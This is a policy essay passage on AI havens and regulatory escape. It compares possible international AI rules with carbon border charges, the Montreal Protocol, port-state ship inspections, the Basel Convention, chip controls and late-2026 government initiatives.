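App stores are a promising place to restrict nudify apps because two companies run the main ones. In March 2026 ISD easily found these apps in both Apple's and Google's stores, but by June the same searches no longer found them. ISD didn't measure whether the apps' users gave up or went to websites, which don't need an app store. Search engines might matter more for the websites, since they supplied 25 percent of visits to the ten largest, compared with 3.6 percent from social media. But more than half of visits came from people who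 went straight to the site.

Payment companies can cut off a seller who uses ordinary cards, so many nudify operators take cryptocurrency. Scammers likewise found a substitute after Telegram closed Huione Guarantee, a market for money laundering and stolen data, in May 2025. Within weeks a rival was handling about as much money, according to the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic.

Seizing the gangs' money has worked better. In 2025 the United States led a seizure of about $15 billion linked to Prince Group, roughly a third of the estimated annual earnings of scam operations in the Mekong. A raid gives a gang a reason to move, but moving its staff doesn't protect the funds it holds abroad. Investigations on this scale are slow, though, and GI-TOC's *Scam centres* (2026) casts doubt on whether they can reach the many small operations.

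Extradition depends on whether the host government wants to give someone up. Cambodia, where China has great influence, sent Chen Zhi to China only after the American seizure. Amerhauser and Goodwin suspect China acted partly to prevent a trial in the United States or Britain, which might have revealed how Prince Group had escaped Chinese police for so long. A city government has far less leverage. Eighteen months after suing, San Francisco still hadn't delivered the court papers to one defendant.

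## How international AI rules could limit escape

San Francisco's trouble serving court papers abroad is common. A government can punish people and companies at home on its own, but it usually needs other governments' help to reach those elsewhere. Treaties can secure that help. The number of countries that must join before a treaty does much good depends on how the harms from different countries combine.

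### Sums and weakest links

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described three ways separate efforts combine into a shared benefit, which can depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the largest effort (the best shot) or on the smallest (the weakest link). The economist Scott Barrett gives an example of each in his Resources essay *Why we need to focus on global public goods*. The climate depends on the sum of all countries' emissions. A single country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Eradicating smallpox required every country to succeed, and if health workers in Somalia had failed to contain the last endemic case in 1977, the disease would still exist.

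Suppose ten countries emit 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide each, and nine of them halve their emissions. At 10 percent leakage, the tenth country emits 45 tonnes more. World emissions fall from 1,000 tonnes to 595. Without leakage they would have fallen to 550, so nine-tenths of the reduction remains.

Suppose each of the ten countries has an AI model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and 100 people a year try to use one. Nine countries require safeguards that stop 99% of attempts. If the 100 people can reach the tenth country's model, they will use that one, and the other nine countries' safeguards will stop nobody. If the tenth country requires the same safeguards, 99 of the 100 attempts will fail. Economists would measure zero leakage in both cases, because no company has moved.

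Accidents fall between these two cases. If ten laboratories each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, their combined chance is 9.6 percent. If nine of them cut their chance to 0.1 percent, the total drops to 1.9 percent. Their precautions still help, even though the tenth laboratory now accounts for more than half of the remaining risk. But a single catastrophe may be enough to defeat the purpose of the rules, and over 50 years the tenth laboratory alone has about a 40 percent chance of causing one. The total would also rise if the most dangerous work moved to that laboratory.

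Fraud and biased hiring decisions harm people one at a time, so a treaty that stopped most of them would be worth having even if some countries stayed outside it. Fake nude images also harm people one at a time, but users can switch to whichever sites are still open, so closing nine sites out of ten may prevent much less than nine-tenths of the harm. Pathogens and powerful hacking tools come closest to being risks where everyone's safety depends on the country with the weakest controls.

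A different pattern may apply to accidents with the most advanced models. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of a disaster that ruins both firms depends on

D = capability of the more advanced firm − level that current safety research can handle

There is no risk while D is zero or less, and the risk tends to grow as D rises above zero. A firm far behind the leader adds no risk, however careless it is. If that is right, a treaty on the most capable models could start with the few countries that have them, and an AI haven would matter only once a developer there caught up. This reasoning understates the risk of deliberate misuse, since an older model may be good enough for a criminal.

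Experts think large harms are likely enough for these differences to matter. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. They still put five risks above 10 percent if cost-effective precautions were taken. The survey counted financial losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, a much lower threshold than its alternative of a million deaths.

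Hirshleifer's analysis offers some hope, because people shirk less when the weakest link decides the outcome and nobody can rely on others to make up the difference. But some countries with smallpox could not eliminate it without help. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, found that raising money for that help was hard even though the benefits were more than 400 times the costs. Countries without the staff to regulate AI may likewise need help more than threats. Governments that earn money from lax rules are a harder case, because no country had a financial reason to keep smallpox.

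### Carbon border charges

Treaty members commonly encourage other countries to join and restrict trade with those that don't meet the treaty's requirements, according to *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023). The EU's carbon border charge puts similar pressure on non-EU countries without relying on a treaty.

The charge makes importers pay for the carbon dioxide released in making goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser. The European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* says the full rules have applied since 1 January 2026. Importers must buy certificates whose price follows the EU's carbon price. If that price is €80 a tonne and a foreign steelmaker has already paid €10 at home, the importer owes roughly €70. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that the Commission set out how to make these deductions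 in November 2026 and recognised Turkey's carbon market. Other governments therefore have a reason to price carbon themselves and keep the revenue.

Nobody can yet measure the results of the EU's carbon border charge, because its certificates go on sale only in February 2027, according to EUROMETAL's *European Commission launches consultation on CBAM certificate trading rules*. An older group of modelling studies predicted average leakage of 14 percent without border charges and 6 percent with them. *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (Walczak, Huremović and Rungi, 2025) models a version that covers every industry in the EU's carbon market. In that model, emissions from making the goods that the EU imports directly fell by 8.84 percent, but total emissions outside the EU fell by only 0.11 percent.

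Exporters can send Europe their cleanest goods and sell the rest elsewhere, which is one reason to expect so little change abroad. China exports just 0.8 percent of the flat steel it makes under the charge. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, estimates that reserving the lowest-carbon products for Europe would cut China's fees in 2034 from €1,385 million to €303 million. This could happen without any change in China's total emissions.

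Companies could also avoid the charge by importing finished goods instead of the metal in them. A provisional deal in December 2026 will extend the charge from 2028 to 417 more products made largely of steel or aluminium, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that the deal also lets the EU temporarily suspend the charge for goods in "serious and unforeseen circumstances".

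The nearest AI counterpart is the EU AI Act's coverage of foreign systems whose output people use in Europe. Like the border charge, it applies to foreign companies without their governments' consent. But customs officers can weigh steel as it arrives, while no border check identifies the model that produced a credit score. There is also no agreed unit of AI risk to charge for. Like the steel exporters, a developer could also sell Europe a well-tested version and everyone else a cheaper one.

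India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU imposed its carbon border charge unilaterally, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). An AI rule that required expensive tests available only in rich countries would probably draw the same complaint.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from any country that hadn't joined, starting on 1 January 1990. In a study of the treaty's trade rules, Brack explains that members also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-members. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by submitting data showing that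 it complied anyway. Negotiators later disagreed about whether the ban was mainly meant to get more countries to join or to stop CFC production moving to non-members.

The treaty began with 46 countries, including all the major producers, and every country had joined by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The trade ban doesn't fully explain this growth, because poorer members also received money and extra time, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell.

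In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) show why such a ban can also fail. Suppose joining a treaty costs a country $5 million a year, and staying out costs it $1 million in lost trade for each country that has joined. Joining is then cheaper only once more than five other countries have joined. Trade threats therefore work best after the most important trading countries have signed up, as they had with the Montreal Protocol.

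Some producers violated the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs even though every country had joined the treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there acted against illegal production, and emissions fell again. Scientists noticed the increase because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, where monitoring stations measure it, but no instrument can detect a hidden AI model that way.

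An AI treaty could copy the trade ban by having members refuse AI services from non-members and refuse to sell them chips. But CFCs were a small group of chemicals, and giving up trade in them cost members little. AI is part of so many products that a similar ban would be far more expensive. UNEP also lists a decision on whether to restrict imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing any, such as electronics cleaned with them. Members never introduced that restriction. Much of what AI produces is like those electronics, because a laboratory can find CFCs in a refrigerator but can't reliably tell which AI system, if any, helped to design it.

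### Inspecting ships in port

Shipping regulators can act against unsafe ships registered in countries with lax oversight without those countries' agreement. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, a 1982 agreement between European maritime authorities that Canada later joined, inspectors board foreign ships in port and check them against international standards. They carry out roughly 17,000 inspections a year, and about 4 percent lead to detention. The authorities also rank the countries where ships are registered by their ships' records, and inspect ships from poorly ranked countries more often. Members can ban a ship from all their ports after repeated detentions.

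The large registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands have ranked well for years. Shipowners lose money whenever inspectors delay a ship, so a flag with a good record is worth paying for. Inspections have probably pushed these registries to compete on safety as well as price.

But inspectors can only check ships that dock. The Prestige was sailing past Spain towards Singapore when it broke up. Hundreds of old tankers now carry Russian oil to buyers in Asia and mostly avoid ports where inspectors might detain them.

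For AI, the ports would be app stores, cloud companies, payment services and regulators in the countries where customers live. They could check a foreign service before letting it reach the public, whatever its home country requires. This should work on companies that want ordinary customers, though inspections could go out of date much sooner than they do for ships, because a company can change its software the next day. Scam gangs that take cryptocurrency and run downloaded models are more like the tankers, because they may never have to pass these checks.

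### Consent before export

The Basel Convention of 1989 gives countries the right to refuse other countries' hazardous waste. *Non party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* quotes the central duty, under which the exporting country must notify the others concerned "in writing" of a proposed shipment. The shipment can't leave until the importing country consents.

Consent has not been enough to protect people in the importing country. Mexico agreed to accept used American car batteries, but the share of underweight babies near its recycling plants rose. Many members of the Basel Convention have since accepted an amendment, in force since 2019, that bans rich countries from sending hazardous waste to poorer ones. EUbusiness reports that new rules prohibit the EU from exporting plastic waste to countries outside the OECD.

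Exporters can also avoid the rules by calling waste something else, such as second-hand goods. A UN-backed study estimated that about 3.3 million tonnes of electronic waste moved from rich countries to poorer ones in 2022 without controls or documents.

An AI version of the consent rules for toxic waste exports would require the seller of a high-risk system to tell the buyer's government what the system does and how it has performed in tests, and then wait for permission. That could help a health ministry with few experts of its own turn down a poor diagnostic tool. It would do nothing about surveillance, because many governments want face recognition, which is generally not true of toxic waste, and the ministry asked for consent might be the customer.

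### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) combine several of these devices in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an international organisation that would set minimum standards for AI and certify countries that enforce them, rather than certifying companies. Members would ban imports of products that involved AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

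Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and if a country fails, its airlines can't start new routes to the United States. The international body can stay small because national regulators do most of the inspecting. A government that wants access to foreign markets has to run a competent regulator, so passing a law without enforcing it shouldn't be enough.

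The proposal would put real pressure on a small AI haven. It would be hard to apply to products made using AI but not containing it, just as the Montreal Protocol was hard to apply to products made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them. It would also be hard to apply to the United States or China, because few countries could afford to stop trading with either.

Two weaker proposals rely on records and reputation. Marwala's United Nations University essay suggests requiring developers to keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained and tested a model, in order to sell it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests continuously rating how well countries comply with international AI rules, with damage to their reputation as the penalty, though a country that advertises its lack of rules might welcome a low rating.

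### Chips and large data centres

Chips are the part of AI most like CFCs: they are physical objects, few companies can make the most advanced ones, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) draw on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to draft one that would ban training above a set amount of computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) instead recommends a conditional treaty, which would allow development above a threshold under strict outside audits.

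Members could enforce either treaty on outsiders by not selling them chips. But Chinese companies got round American export controls by renting chips in Southeast Asia. A treaty would therefore have to cover rentals as well as sales, and the countries that host data centres would have to be members.

Any fixed limit on computation would also weaken over time. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. An ability that takes 10^26 calculations today would then come within a limit of 10^25 in a little over three years, and would take about 10^23 in ten. That delay could still be valuable if researchers used it to develop defences.

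Chip controls work best against dangers that come only from the most advanced models, but they hardly affect the smaller published models that scammers and nudify sites can use.

### Banning exports of what is illegal at home

An export ban could stop European companies from selling AI systems abroad that the AI Act prohibits at home. Since 2006 the EU has had a similar export ban on equipment with no practical use except execution or torture, such as gallows and electric chairs.

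If the EU acted alone, some buyers would switch to other suppliers, such as China's facial recognition companies. An export ban would also have the same exceptions as the law it was based on, so a European company could still export a lie detector to a foreign border agency.

### The case for some fragmentation

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold doubt that countries should always want the same rules. Their article *AI regulation* (2025) treats regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies decide whether to comply or evade. The government can then pursue the evaders or tolerate them, and companies can leave the market. When many governments make these choices at once, four outcomes are possible.

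- Multiple local regimes. Countries keep different rules and accept some evasion.
- Harmonisation. Governments agree common rules or recognise each other's, as competition authorities have partly done when reviewing mergers.
- Unilateral imposition. One large market's rules spread through the Brussels effect. Apple adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.
- Global fragmentation. Rules differ so much that companies must build separate products for each country or abandon some markets.

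Lancieri and colleagues call the first outcome "benign fragmentation", in which Europe can choose stricter consumer protection than the United States and companies can still operate in both. They think it can work if compliance is fairly cheap and companies don't depend heavily on selling one product everywhere. They also warn that common rules could be worse than different ones, because companies might persuade every government to adopt the same weak standard.

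This argument works well for harms that stay local or add up case by case. If 5 percent of hiring tools evade a country's law, the law can still protect most applicants, and other countries can learn from its mistakes. Tolerating 5 percent evasion makes much less sense for models that could help someone start a pandemic. A treaty could require common rules for a few such dangers and leave hiring, credit and self-driving cars to each country.

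In 2025 Lancieri and colleagues expected "strategic fragmentation", in which countries protect their independence in areas such as chips and training data and cooperate only where it benefits them. They cited, as one sign of this, the proposed ten-year ban on US state AI laws, which the Senate then rejected.

### The initiatives of late 2026

More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing the most advanced AI, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Governments have so far offered less than the letter asked for.

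| Initiative | Applies to outsiders? | Covers governments' own uses? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No | No, it covers companies |
| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | No | Not settled |
| China's draft AI export controls | Only by limiting what they can get from China | No, it covers exports |

The White House Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know exactly what to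 check.

Outside audits could still help companies restrain themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms race when the risk is low, and both may hold back when it is high enough. Holding back is harder if a firm can hide its progress for a while and build a lead before its rival responds. Audits would help with this only if rivals could learn the results. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield add in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies cooperate more readily when they gain little by breaking an agreement. The Accord does not reduce what a company outside it could gain by being less careful.

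Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a Manchester Compact during Britain's presidency in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. G20 agreements aren't legally binding, but the group includes the United States and China, the countries a treaty on the most capable models would need most. Governments could write the promise of human oversight to cover police and armies as well as companies.

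China's draft rules, published on 16 October, would control exports of 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the rules cover deploying restricted models overseas but exempt use through websites or apps and technology that is already public. A scam gang could therefore keep using a Chinese model online or download one that is already available. One stated aim is to prevent misuse, but the draft was also a move in China's rivalry with the United States. Chinese and US export controls would be much more effective against AI havens if the two countries agreed on which buyers to refuse.

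### Why exemptions would survive a treaty

If every country adopted the EU AI Act word for word, no AI haven would remain. But border agencies could still use AI lie detectors where national law allowed them, police could still keep their systems out of the public register, and the Act would still not cover military systems.

Governments have a selfish reason to act against a haven, because it may take their companies' business or harm their citizens. They have much less reason to act against each other's exemptions. German companies don't lose sales, for example, if Greece uses an untested system in an asylum camp. The governments negotiating the treaty also want this freedom for their own agencies. The countries whose citizens face these tools at foreign borders could object, perhaps in negotiations over visas, but many are poor and have little to bargain with.

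Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI, which makes it easier for governments to accept but leaves out their armed forces. Older agreements have similar gaps. Port inspectors can detain a foreign cargo ship but can't board a foreign warship, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

Treaties can restrict a government's own conduct when other governments feel threatened by it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons and admit international inspectors. It also forbids soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare, though police may still use it on crowds at home.
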